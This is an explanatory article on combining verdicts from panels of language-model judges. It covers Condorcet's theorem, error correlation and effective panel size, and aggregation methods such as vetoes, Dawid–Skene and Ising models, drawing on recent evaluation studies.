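The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result about majority votes in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges vote on a question with two possible answers, each judge is right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If p is below one half, adding judges makes the majority worse, and its accuracy approaches zero.

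The three independent judges from the previous section are each right 80% of the time. All three are right on 51.2% of items, and exactly two are right on another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right on 89.6%. With five such judges, the majority is right on 94.2% of items, and with nine, on 98.0%.

The theorem's independence condition applies to the judges' errors, not their verdicts. Under this condition, one judge's mistake on an item does not make another judge's mistake on it more likely. Two accurate judges can meet the condition and still agree on most items, because both are usually right.

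Now suppose the three judges are independent on half the items but always agree on the other half, where they are still right 80% of the time. On those items the panel is no better than one judge, so its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 89.6% + 0.5 × 80%, or 84.8%. Each judge is as accurate as before, but the panel has lost half its advantage over a single judge.

### From error correlation to an effective number

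To measure *error correlation*, evaluators give each judge a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every other item, then correlate the two judges' columns. With only ones and zeros, the correlation is the phi coefficient:

φ = (w − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, and w is the share of items that both judges get wrong. In the example, each judge is wrong on 20% of items, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4%. Both are wrong on 12% (2% from the independent half and 10% from the other half), so φ is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5.

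The *effective number of judges* converts this correlation into a panel size. For each item, take the share of judges that are wrong. If every judge's errors have variance σ² and the mean correlation between judges is φ, the variance of that share for k judges is

σ²/k × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With independent judges it would be σ²/k. Setting the first expression equal to the variance for some number of independent judges and solving for that number gives

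effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Survey statisticians use the same correction when they interview several people from one neighbourhood. If φ is 0, k judges count as k independent judges, and if φ is 1, they count as one. As k grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/φ.

| Judges | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.391 | φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 1.68 | 1.36 |
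| 5 | 3.57 | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.47 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 2.18 | 1.55 |
| No limit | 10.00 | 5.00 | 2.56 | 1.67 |

At a correlation of 0.391, nine judges provide as much information as 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise that figure above about 2.6. Halving the correlation among the nine would help more than adding any number of judges.

The effective number describes the variance of the votes and doesn't determine how accurate the majority is. Three judges, each with 80% accuracy and with an error correlation of 0.5 between each pair, have an effective number of 1.5. If all three are wrong together on 12% of items and exactly one is wrong on another 24%, the majority is right 88% of the time. But if exactly two are wrong on 24% of items and all three on another 4%, the majority is right only 72% of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

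### Nine judges from seven families

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which used a panel of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

The main test used ChaosNLI, a collection of short reasoning items with 100 human labels each. In two of its datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge reads two observations and picks the more plausible of two explanations for what happened in between. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally among those on which people disagreed a little, moderately and a lot. The most common human label counted as correct. Another test used 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

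| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy of a simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The last row shows what the same judges would achieve if their errors were independent. To simulate this, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them. For each judge and group, Kohli counted how often the judge gave each label when the correct one was, say, "contradiction". The simulation then drew each judge's vote separately from those frequencies, 10,000 times per item. The simulated judges therefore make the same kinds of mistakes as the real ones, at the same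 rates, including more mistakes on contested items. But within each group, a mistake by one judge doesn't change the chance that another makes one.

The real panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the simulated one on the ChaosNLI datasets and 7 points short on RewardBench. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Weighting the votes recovered little of the shortfall.

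The effective number is calculated on the assumption that all pairs of judges are about equally correlated, but on MNLI the correlations ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. This made little difference, since a calculation without that assumption gave 2.16 instead of 2.18.

The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, MNLI, the panel led by 0.2 points, or two items. A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member because weaker judges can outvote that member, and they do so more often if they share mistakes. Removing any one of six judges from the MNLI panel made it more accurate. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors were closely correlated with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. The 95% interval for that gain runs from 0.1 to 2.6 points, so the true gain may be tiny.

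Kohli also estimated an effective number for people by drawing ten human labels at random for each item. The estimate was between 4.0 and 5.8, about twice the figure for the nine models. This comparison probably favours people, because random draws can't show whether particular annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

### Prompts, reasoning and model families

Changing the prompt or the temperature didn't make the judges more independent. When Kohli reworded the MNLI prompt, reversed the order of the labels or raised the temperature to 0.5, the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering (*chain-of-thought*) raised the error correlation from 0.391 to 0.456, reduced the effective number to 1.94, and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to the judges reasoning in similar ways and so making the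 same mistakes, but didn't examine the reasoning itself.

On MNLI, errors were only slightly less correlated between models from different developers than between models from the same developer. The mean error correlation was 0.389 for pairs from different developers, compared with 0.437 for the two OpenAI models and 0.435 for the two Meta models. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.603. The panel contained only two same-developer pairs, so the effect of a shared developer can't be estimated precisely. The difference between same-developer and different-developer pairs was also larger on RewardBench, at 0.109.

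Kohli then kept only the most accurate judge from each family. These seven judges had an effective number of 1.93, below the average of 2.09 for all possible panels of seven. The better judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

A much larger study found the same pattern among models that answer questions rather than grade answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Sharing a developer or an architecture increased the correlation, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

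Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results on bias showed that varying the model is still better than varying the prompt. But a panel of models from three developers may be far from equivalent to three independent judges, and measuring the difference requires checking the panel's errors on labelled items.

### Thirty-two judges and two targets

In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested a larger panel of mostly newer judges on the same three ChaosNLI datasets. The 32 judges came from ten developers and included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3. Their effective number was 1.97 on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, slightly lower than that of Kohli's nine judges.

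The mean error correlation among the 32 judges must have been between about 0.43 and 0.49 for their effective number to be so low. Kohli's panel had correlations of 0.33 to 0.39 on these datasets. The higher correlation in the larger panel is consistent with the finding that more accurate models make more similar errors, although the two panels also differ in other ways.

These figures count a verdict as simply right or wrong. Li and colleagues also asked how well the panel reproduced the whole spread of human opinion. Suppose that 60% of people choose one label for an item, 30% a second and 10% a third. A panel matches them perfectly if its votes split the same way, and its error is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of shares. If the human shares are h₁, h₂ and h₃, the expected error of m people drawn at random is

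(1 − h₁² − h₂² − h₃²) / m

which is 0.54/m for this item. If all 32 judges choose the first label, the panel's error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.26. About two randomly chosen people would have the same expected error (0.54/0.26 = 2.1). When the target is the majority label, the same unanimous panel has made no error at all.

On average across all items, the 32 judges matched the spread of human labels as well as 2.3 people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. By the study's projection, doubling the panel to 64 similar judges would add at most 0.12 of a person. The panel's effective size therefore depends on its purpose. A team that needs correct labels should use the first count, and one that wants to predict how people will divide should use this second count.

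Li and colleagues repeated the test with a different set of 32 judges and 1,000 online comments, each rated for toxicity by at least 50 people. The panel was equivalent to 1.7 judges by the first measure and 1.5 people by the second.

Reordering the answer options was a poor way to add variety. It changed some of a judge's labels, but in 86 of 91 tests the judge stayed more similar to the rest of the panel than if the same share of its labels had changed independently.

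Choosing different members helped more than adding members. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges on each dataset, then searched for better panels by replacing at most two of them. They compared the candidates using a measure of diversity based on how similarly the judges departed from the human labels. In all eight combinations of dataset and panel size, the replacements raised diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The new panels also matched the spread of human labels better, by the equivalent of 11% to 33% more people.

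The removed judges ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. A strong judge adds little to a panel that already contains judges with the same weaknesses, while a weaker judge may get some of the disputed items right.

The accuracy gains need testing on new items, because Li and colleagues chose the panels and measured them on the same 1,000 items, after comparing thousands of candidates for each panel. A gain of 0.1 points is one item, and a search that wide will find some improvements by luck. Diversity alone is also an unreliable guide, since a judge that makes unusual errors increases it. On AlphaNLI, ranking panels by diversity correlated only weakly (between 0.22 and 0.42) with ranking them by agreement with people.

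### Grading essays and reviewing papers

Most of this evidence comes from tasks where a judge picks one label from a short list. Judges that grade longer texts could differ in more ways, so their errors might be less correlated.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested judges on rubrics for essays and dialogues. Three language-model judges graded 84 items on which Decider Choice, one of the paper's cheaper grading models, had been confidently wrong. Of their 252 verdicts, 218 repeated the error, compared with 120.7 expected. The study suggests that the rubric's wording may point clearly to one answer, so that any judge who follows it will be marked wrong when the human label differs. If so, the rubric or the label may be at fault rather than the judges.

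Peer review is much more open-ended, because a reviewer has to find a paper's weaknesses as well as score it. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had up to eight models review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. The models came from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families.

Individually, the eight models agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as other human reviewers did. Together, however, they scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors, and their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised.

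Discussion didn't correct the shared errors. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), a news report on the study, the models' ratings moved closer together after they read one another's reviews, but no closer to the human ratings. Nine models also took the role of area chair, the person who recommends whether to accept a paper. When they read AI reviews, all nine went against the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Some of this gap is expected, because the conferences based their decisions on those human reviews.

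Wei, Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored the reviewers' independence and improved the panel's scores.

The study measures agreement with people, whose ratings are a noisy standard in peer review. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) examined 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. One reviewer's rating had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the average of the other two, which implies a correlation of about 0.15 between two individual reviewers. An earlier comparison it cites, for ICLR 2025, found 0.41. By the formula for averaged scores in the previous section, three reviewers would have a combined reliability of about 0.35 in the first case and 0.68 in the second. Being "worth three human reviewers" can therefore mean quite different levels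 of reliability at different conferences.

A review can miss points that people raised and still be good. The measure of missed weaknesses doesn't count problems that only the models found. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews that were written by well-paid experts and that editors and authors had considered unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure King and Worthington could construct.

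Eight AI reviews can largely repeat each other even if each is better than a human review. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews from ICLR 2026 and found that the AI reviewers agreed too much, both on the same paper and across papers. It also found that rewriting a paper with a language model could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. If every member of a panel gives higher scores to papers rewritten this way, adding more such members does not correct the inflated scores.

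### Shared errors, bad labels and hard items

In these studies, an "error" is a judgment that differs from the reference label, but the label itself may be wrong. A wrong label makes all the good judges look wrong at the same time.

Suppose each judge is right on 90% of pass/fail items and the judges' errors are independent, but 10% of the reference labels are wrong. Each judge disagrees with 10% of the correct labels and 90% of the wrong ones, or 18% overall. Any two judges both disagree with the label on 9% of items. The correlation between their apparent errors is then (0.09 − 0.18²) / (0.18 × 0.82), which is 0.39. Nine independent judges would therefore seem equivalent to only 2.2, as in Kohli's MNLI results. Their majority would be right on 99.9% of items but match only about 90% of the labels.

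Some of Kohli's data fits this explanation. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got "wrong", 36 came from the third of the sample on which people disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, no label had the support of half the annotators. On average, 35% of the annotators had given the panel's answer.

Ambiguous labels probably don't explain most of the correlation between judges' errors. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of judges was still only 2.67. It was even lower on RewardBench, whose labels don't come from a vote, but that is weaker evidence than it looks because fixed labels can also be wrong. If the judges were independent and each right 95% of the time, wrong labels on 5% of the pairs would produce a correlation of 0.45. The second count by Li and colleagues doesn't require choosing one correct label, and their 32 judges were still worth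 fewer than four people.

Even that count depends on who supplied the labels, as Narayanan's comparison of experts and crowdworkers showed. Pooling the labels of people who disagree can also mislead, because it often makes judges appear to match or surpass humans, according to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026). Items whose answers a computer can check would provide a cleaner test of error correlation.

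Judges may also fail together because some items are hard. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. If difficulty for people fully explained the shared errors, the correlation between judges' errors would have stayed at 0.391, but it fell to 0.060. When the simulation used ten difficulty groups instead of three, difficulty still left 66% to 87% of the shortfall unexplained.

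Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, concluded instead that most of the shared failure was consistent with difficult items rather than a common flaw in the models. Across 27,842 items, the median agreement between models, corrected for chance, was 0.498. After an adjustment for each item's difficulty, measured from the models' own results, the median remaining correlation was −0.018.

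The two results are compatible, because items can be hard for language models without being hard for people. An adjustment for difficulty based on the models' own failures removes whatever they all get wrong, including mistakes caused by similar training. The cause of a shared mistake doesn't change the majority vote, which is wrong either way, but it does affect the remedy. More capable judges should help with items that are merely hard, but not necessarily with a misconception that the most capable models share.

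The comparison with the best single judge has a different weakness, because nobody can identify that judge without reference labels. The best judge was Qwen3 32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the panel's 72.0% was 4.5 points above the expected accuracy of a judge chosen at random. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a team with no labels. A team with labels should check whether one judge does better than the panel, and confirm the result on items it didn't use to choose the judge.

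The same labels can be used to calculate the effective number. Kohli's estimates became stable at about 200 to 300 items. Kohli recommends treating a panel's results with caution if the effective number is less than half the number of judges, but this rule penalises large panels. At a correlation of 0.391, three judges pass with an effective number of 1.68 and nine fail with 2.18, although the nine provide more information. Comparing the effective number with and without each judge is more useful because it shows how much that judge adds.

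## Combining several verdicts into one

An *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns several verdicts on an item into one result. The simplest rules treat all judges alike. Others give some judges more influence, based on either labelled items or patterns in the verdicts.

### Five common rules

| Rule | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The label that most judges chose | Judges are about equally accurate, are usually right on good and bad outputs alike, and make different mistakes |
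| Mean | The average score | Errors are moderate and cancel out |
| Median | The middle score | Fewer than half the judges are far off |
| Veto | "Fail" if a set number of judges fail the output | Judges often pass bad outputs but seldom fail good ones |
| Weighted vote | The label with the largest total weight | The weights match the judges' accuracy, and the judges make different mistakes |

If three judges score an answer 8, 7 and 0, the mean is 5 and the median is 7. The median is the better result if the 0 came from a parsing error. But if the third judge was the only one to detect that the answer cites an invented source, the median discards the one correct verdict.

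In a weighted vote between two labels, the best weight for a judge is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the judge is right. This assumes that p is the same for both labels and that the judges' errors are independent. A judge that is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, one that is right 85% of the time gets 1.73, and one that guesses at random gets 0.

### Two judges that always vote alike

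Suppose two judges are each right on 70% of items and always give the same verdict, while a third is right on 85%. Under majority voting, the pair decides every result, so the panel is right 70% of the time. If all three judges made independent errors, the majority would be right 84.7% of the time, about as often as the third judge alone.

The weighted vote only narrowly solves this. The pair has a combined weight of 1.69 and the third judge has a weight of 1.73, so the third judge decides every item. Because the formula counts the pair's evidence twice, their combined weight would rise to 1.79 if they were right 71% of the time. They would then win every vote, and the panel would be right only 71% of the time. Choosing good weights therefore requires knowing which judges vote together as well as how accurate each one is.

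### Judges that pass almost everything

Independent errors don't help if every judge is too lenient. If each of three independent judges passes a bad output 75% of the time, the majority passes it 84% of the time (0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25). With nine such judges, the majority passes it 95% of the time. Each judge is usually wrong on bad outputs, so a larger panel does worse, as Condorcet's theorem predicts.

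Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found judges much like these in *Beyond Consensus*. The researchers had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. All 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid, and human experts labelled the feedback written by six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so judges could miss most of it and still have high overall accuracy.

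A majority vote of all 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, and all 14 judges missed the same 26% of it. If the judges made errors independently and each missed as much as 85% of the invalid feedback, all of them would miss the same item only 10% of the time. The judges were therefore making the same mistakes as well as being lenient.

If a judge passes 96% of good outputs and 75% of bad ones, a fail is much stronger evidence than a pass. A pass multiplies the odds that an output is good by only 1.28 (0.96/0.75), while a fail divides them by 6.25 (0.25/0.04). If 7.5% of outputs are bad and 14 such judges make independent errors, an output that three judges fail and 11 pass is more likely to be bad than good.

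A *minority veto* rejects feedback when a set number of judges, fewer than half, call it invalid. Jain and colleagues tried several thresholds with 14 judges, and a threshold of 4 worked best. They assessed each rule by how closely it estimated the share of valid feedback from each of the six labelled models. The veto's largest error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote and 17.6 for the worst single judge.

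At first, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, mostly because of formatting faults, and the majority rule's largest error was 14.8 points. The rule required eight "valid" votes, so a missing verdict counted against the feedback. The error fell to 4.8 points after the researchers repaired the data and reduced the missing share to 3.5%. A veto is less sensitive to missing verdicts because it counts only explicit "invalid" votes.

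The researchers used the human labels to choose the threshold of four, so a team with a different task would need labels to choose its own. The veto's accuracy also comes partly from errors that cancel out. It accepted 95.5% of valid feedback and caught 30.9% of invalid feedback. If 75 of 1,000 pieces of feedback were invalid, a veto with those rates would wrongly accept 52 and wrongly reject 42. It would estimate that 93.5% of the feedback was valid, close to the true 92.5%. But 42 of the 65 pieces it rejected would be valid, so it would be a poor way to decide which feedback to withhold from students.

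### Correcting a pass rate with labelled data

A team that knows a judge's two error rates can correct its pass rate directly. Let g be the true share of valid outputs, a the share of valid outputs that the judge accepts, and c the share of invalid outputs that it catches. The judge then accepts a share

P = g × a + (1 − g)(1 − c)

of all outputs, and solving for g gives

g = (P + c − 1) / (a + c − 1)

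If a judge with a = 0.97 and c = 0.25 accepts 95% of a model's outputs, the corrected share is 0.20/0.22, or 91%. If it accepts 96%, the corrected share is 95%. Each one-point change in the judge's pass rate moves the estimate by about 4.5 points, so a correction from a single lenient judge is very imprecise.

Jain and colleagues therefore fitted this equation to every combination of judge and model at once. They had 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns: a true share for each of the 14 models and two rates for each of the 14 judges. They used labelled feedback from some of the models to constrain the fit. With no labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because the fit tended to reproduce the judges' leniency. Labels for one model were enough to match the best voting rule, and labels for five reduced the error to 1.2 points.

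Comparing that 1.2 with the veto's 2.8 exaggerates the improvement, because 1.2 is an average and 2.8 is the largest of six errors. The average covers six tests of one model each, since using five of the six labelled models leaves only one for testing. Still, on the unrepaired data, the worst of those tests had a smaller error than the veto's 4.4 points.

The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model. If a new model makes subtler mistakes than the labelled ones, judges will catch fewer of them and the correction will be too small. The method also corrects only the overall share and can't identify which outputs are invalid.

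### One broken judge

When judges give scores, a single faulty judge can distort the mean. If one of three scores is wrong by 300 points, the mean is wrong by 100. *RoPoLL* proves that this error has no upper limit, whatever the size of the panel, because a larger fault can always offset a larger number of judges. In practice, a program can reject scores outside the scale, which limits the shift one judge can cause to the width of the scale divided by the number of judges.

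Faulty scores that stay within the scale can still add up. Suppose every judge fails to return a readable score on a share α of items, and the pipeline records each failure as 0. For answers that deserve an 8, the mean score falls by 8α on average, however many judges there are. In *RoPoLL*'s data, the average failure rate was 0.59% on one benchmark and 3.38% on another, where the smallest judge, Gemma 4B, failed on 33% of the multilingual items. A rate of 3.38% would lower the mean for such answers by 0.27 points. Recording failures as blanks avoids this but doesn't help with a judge that gives everything nearly full marks.

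The median resists both kinds of fault as long as fewer than half the judges are broken. A trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme scores before averaging, can do the same, but someone has to decide how many to drop. For judges that score several qualities, *RoPoLL* recommends the *geometric median*, the set of scores with the smallest total distance to all the judges' sets. For example, most judges might score an answer near 2.5 on each of two qualities, on a scale from 0 to 5, while one judge returns 0 and 5. Each of that judge's scores is possible, but the pair is far from the others and has less influence. With only one quality, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

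The researchers tested this with 13 open-weight judges on three benchmarks, replacing up to half the verdicts with artificial faults. When the faulty scores were random extremes of the scale, the geometric median's error was about 19% lower than the mean's. When faulty scores could be arbitrarily large, its error was lower by orders of magnitude, but an ordinary median did about as well. With ordinary random noise and no broken judges, the mean did better. Robust rules therefore protect against occasional faults with little downside. They don't protect against the leniency in the Singapore study, where most of the judges were wrong in the same direction.

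### Estimating error rates without labels

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate observers' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. For a panel of judges, it works as follows:

1. Start with a guess about each item, such as the share of judges that passed it.
2. Treat the guesses as labels, and estimate how often each judge passes good items and fails bad ones.
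3. Use those rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each item is good.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A judge that often departs from the emerging consensus loses influence. For pass/fail verdicts, the result is a weighted vote in which each judge's weight is

ln[ac / ((1 − a)(1 − c))]

where a and c are the shares of good and bad items that it labels correctly.

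*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains that the method assumes judges vote independently once the item's true label is fixed. Swapping "good" and "bad" throughout fits the verdicts equally well, so the fit alone can't show which label is which. The study chooses the version that agrees better with the majority vote, so it still relies on the majority being right more often than wrong. When judges share mistakes, the method treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy and gives them more weight.

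It also needs a lot of data when the scale has many grades. With five grades, it has to estimate a table of 20 independent probabilities for each judge. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) uses the order of the grades to reduce this to five numbers per judge: four cut-offs between grades and one number for how strongly the judge's scores follow quality. It also uses scores on related qualities, since an incoherent summary is often less relevant too.

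Ahn proves that Dawid and Skene's method needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy, even when the assumptions of both methods hold. On three benchmarks, AGORA's combined scores had the highest correlation with human ratings among the methods tested. The theory also shows that a plain mean can be more accurate than a weighted one when there are few items and the judges are similar. Estimating weights introduces errors that shrink as items are added, while the accuracy lost by weighting judges equally depends on how much they differ.

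### Weighting pairwise judges

For pairwise comparisons, the standard way to turn verdicts into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer i a strength sᵢ and assumes that the probability of i beating j is

1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, extend this to panels with BT-σ, a model that divides the difference in strength between two answers by a number σ for each judge. If two answers differ in strength by 1, a judge with a σ of 0.5 would prefer the better one 88% of the time, and a judge with a σ of 2 only 62% of the time. The model estimates the strengths and the σ values together, without labels.

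It can do this because a consistent judge's preferences fit a single ranking. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has preferences that fit no ranking, and such cycles raise its σ and reduce its influence. On SummEval, 1/σ had a correlation of 0.90 with freedom from cycles and 0.72 with the judge's agreement with human scores.

The panel consisted of eight small open-weight models. The table shows their average rank correlation with human scores on SummEval, multiplied by 100.

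| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Averaging the judges' preference probabilities | 45.15 |
| Bradley–Terry with equal judges | 49.40 |
| Best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, with Bradley–Terry | 50.40 |
| BT-σ | 50.50 |

Most of the improvement over simple averaging came from fitting a ranking. Weighting the judges, as BT-σ does, added 1.1 points and brought the panel level with its best member, Gemma, without anyone having to know that Gemma was the best judge. On coherence, one of the four qualities, Gemma by itself did better than BT-σ (61.20 to 57.38).

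The main version of BT-σ uses the probability a judge assigns to each choice, which many commercial models don't reveal. Qian and colleagues also acknowledge that if most judges consistently prefer longer answers, their preferences still fit a ranking, so BT-σ can't identify the bias.

### Learning which judges vote together

The methods so far estimate how good each judge is but not which judges repeat one another. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add this using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. For an item with true label y, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

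exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

Here Jⱼ is 1 if judge j votes "yes" and 0 otherwise, and the second sum covers every pair of judges. hⱼ measures judge j's tendency to vote yes. A positive Wⱼₖ means that judges j and k vote yes together more often than hⱼ and hₖ alone would predict. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the labels and estimating these numbers, as in Dawid and Skene's method.

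In the simpler version, W is the same for both labels. The result is still a weighted vote, but the weights account for judges that repeat each other. In the fuller version, W depends on the label, so the pattern of agreement is also evidence. Suppose the judges always agree on good outputs, voting all yes half the time and all no the other half, but vote at random on bad ones. Each judge votes yes on half of the good outputs and half of the bad ones, so no weighted vote can separate the two groups. But with a large panel, a unanimous vote in either direction almost certainly means that the output is good.

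Real panels are less extreme, but ignoring such patterns can reverse a verdict. Balasubramanian and colleagues constructed an example with three judges in which a calculation that assumes independence gives one label a probability of 97%, when the correct probability is 4%. Both calculations use the right voting rates for each judge.

Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* reports the results for a panel of ten judges on three yes-or-no tasks:

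| Task | Ising model | Weighted vote | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 0.912 | 0.820 | 0.804 |
| Is a comment toxic? | 0.792 | 0.694 | 0.695 |
| Is a summary correct? | 0.806 | 0.737 | 0.561 |

The Ising model's accuracy is 7 to 10 percentage points higher than the weighted vote's.

### Why another study found almost no gain

Kohli reached a much more pessimistic conclusion with the nine judges from the previous section. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a majority vote on MNLI (70.7% versus 72.0%) and slightly better on AlphaNLI (89.5% versus 88.7%). Weighting each judge by its accuracy on labelled items gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. At best, these methods closed 11% of the gap between the panel and a simulated panel with independent errors. A method that also used the correlations between judges' errors closed 20.6%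 of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

The test of accuracy weights had little room to show a gain. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged from 64.4% to 71.8%, and Kohli weighted each judge's vote by its accuracy. The four best judges had a total weight of 2.78 and the five worst had 3.30, so the larger group won whenever the vote split five to four. The weights could change the result only when labels tied for the most votes, which happened on 11 of the 1,000 items.

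Kohli also argues that no weighting can get a third independent vote from a panel with an effective number of about 2.2. But the effective number describes a panel whose votes count equally. In the example with two identical judges, giving the third judge all the weight raises the panel's accuracy from 70% to 85%. Kohli did not test the Ising model, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other.

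The Ising results also have weaknesses, including their baselines. The Amazon article says the weighted vote uses historical accuracy, but the paper estimates the weights without labels, much as Dawid and Skene did. About half the summaries were correct, so a majority vote with an accuracy of 0.561 was hardly better than giving the same verdict every time. Judges this inaccurate may all err in the same direction, in which case a veto might achieve much of the same gain. The published comparison covers only the two voting rules, not a veto or the best single judge.

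The tasks may also favour a flexible method. For half of the comments in the toxicity test, between 25% and 75% of human annotators had chosen "toxic", and the reference label was "toxic" if at least half had. In the passage test, a passage counted as relevant only if one of its sentences answered the question. Judges could easily share a looser or stricter standard than these. The Ising model can partly adjust for that if it shows up in how the votes cluster. Kohli's items included many where people disagreed about the meaning of a sentence, and judges' errors on those items may leave no such pattern.

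The fuller Ising model also needs plenty of data. For ten judges it has 111 numbers to estimate, compared with 21 for Dawid and Skene's method. The researchers fitted it to 2,500 passages, 3,000 comments and 1,000 summaries. Its accuracy also depended on the panel. In an earlier version of the study with six judges, it was about as accurate as with ten on passages (0.90) and comments (0.79), but scored only 0.68 on summaries, where the weighted vote scored 0.61.

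The missing comparison with a single judge matters because a combined verdict is often no better than the best member's. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested a panel on replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Clinicians helped write seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion. Two people without clinical training applied these criteria to 64 replies and settled their disagreements by discussion. The majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the resulting labels, compared with 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi K2.

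A difference of 0.01 on 64 replies is negligible, so the panel matched its best member and clearly beat the average of 0.66. But the panel's kappa varied widely by question. It was 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help and 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion.

Labels can also be used to train a judge. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, compares a majority vote of eight untrained judges with one small model, Qwen3 8B, trained on such preferences. The majority vote matched the human verdict, which was either a preferred answer or a tie, only 47.9% of the time in one test condition and 50.4% in the other. The trained model did significantly better in both.

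A team without labels can reasonably default to a majority vote or a median. With yes-or-no verdicts on a thousand or more items, a model that allows for dependence between judges is also worth trying. Checking whether that model improves accuracy requires a labelled sample. The comparison should include the best single judge and a vote with an adjusted threshold, with both the judge and the threshold chosen using items outside that sample.

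## Acting on agreement and disagreement

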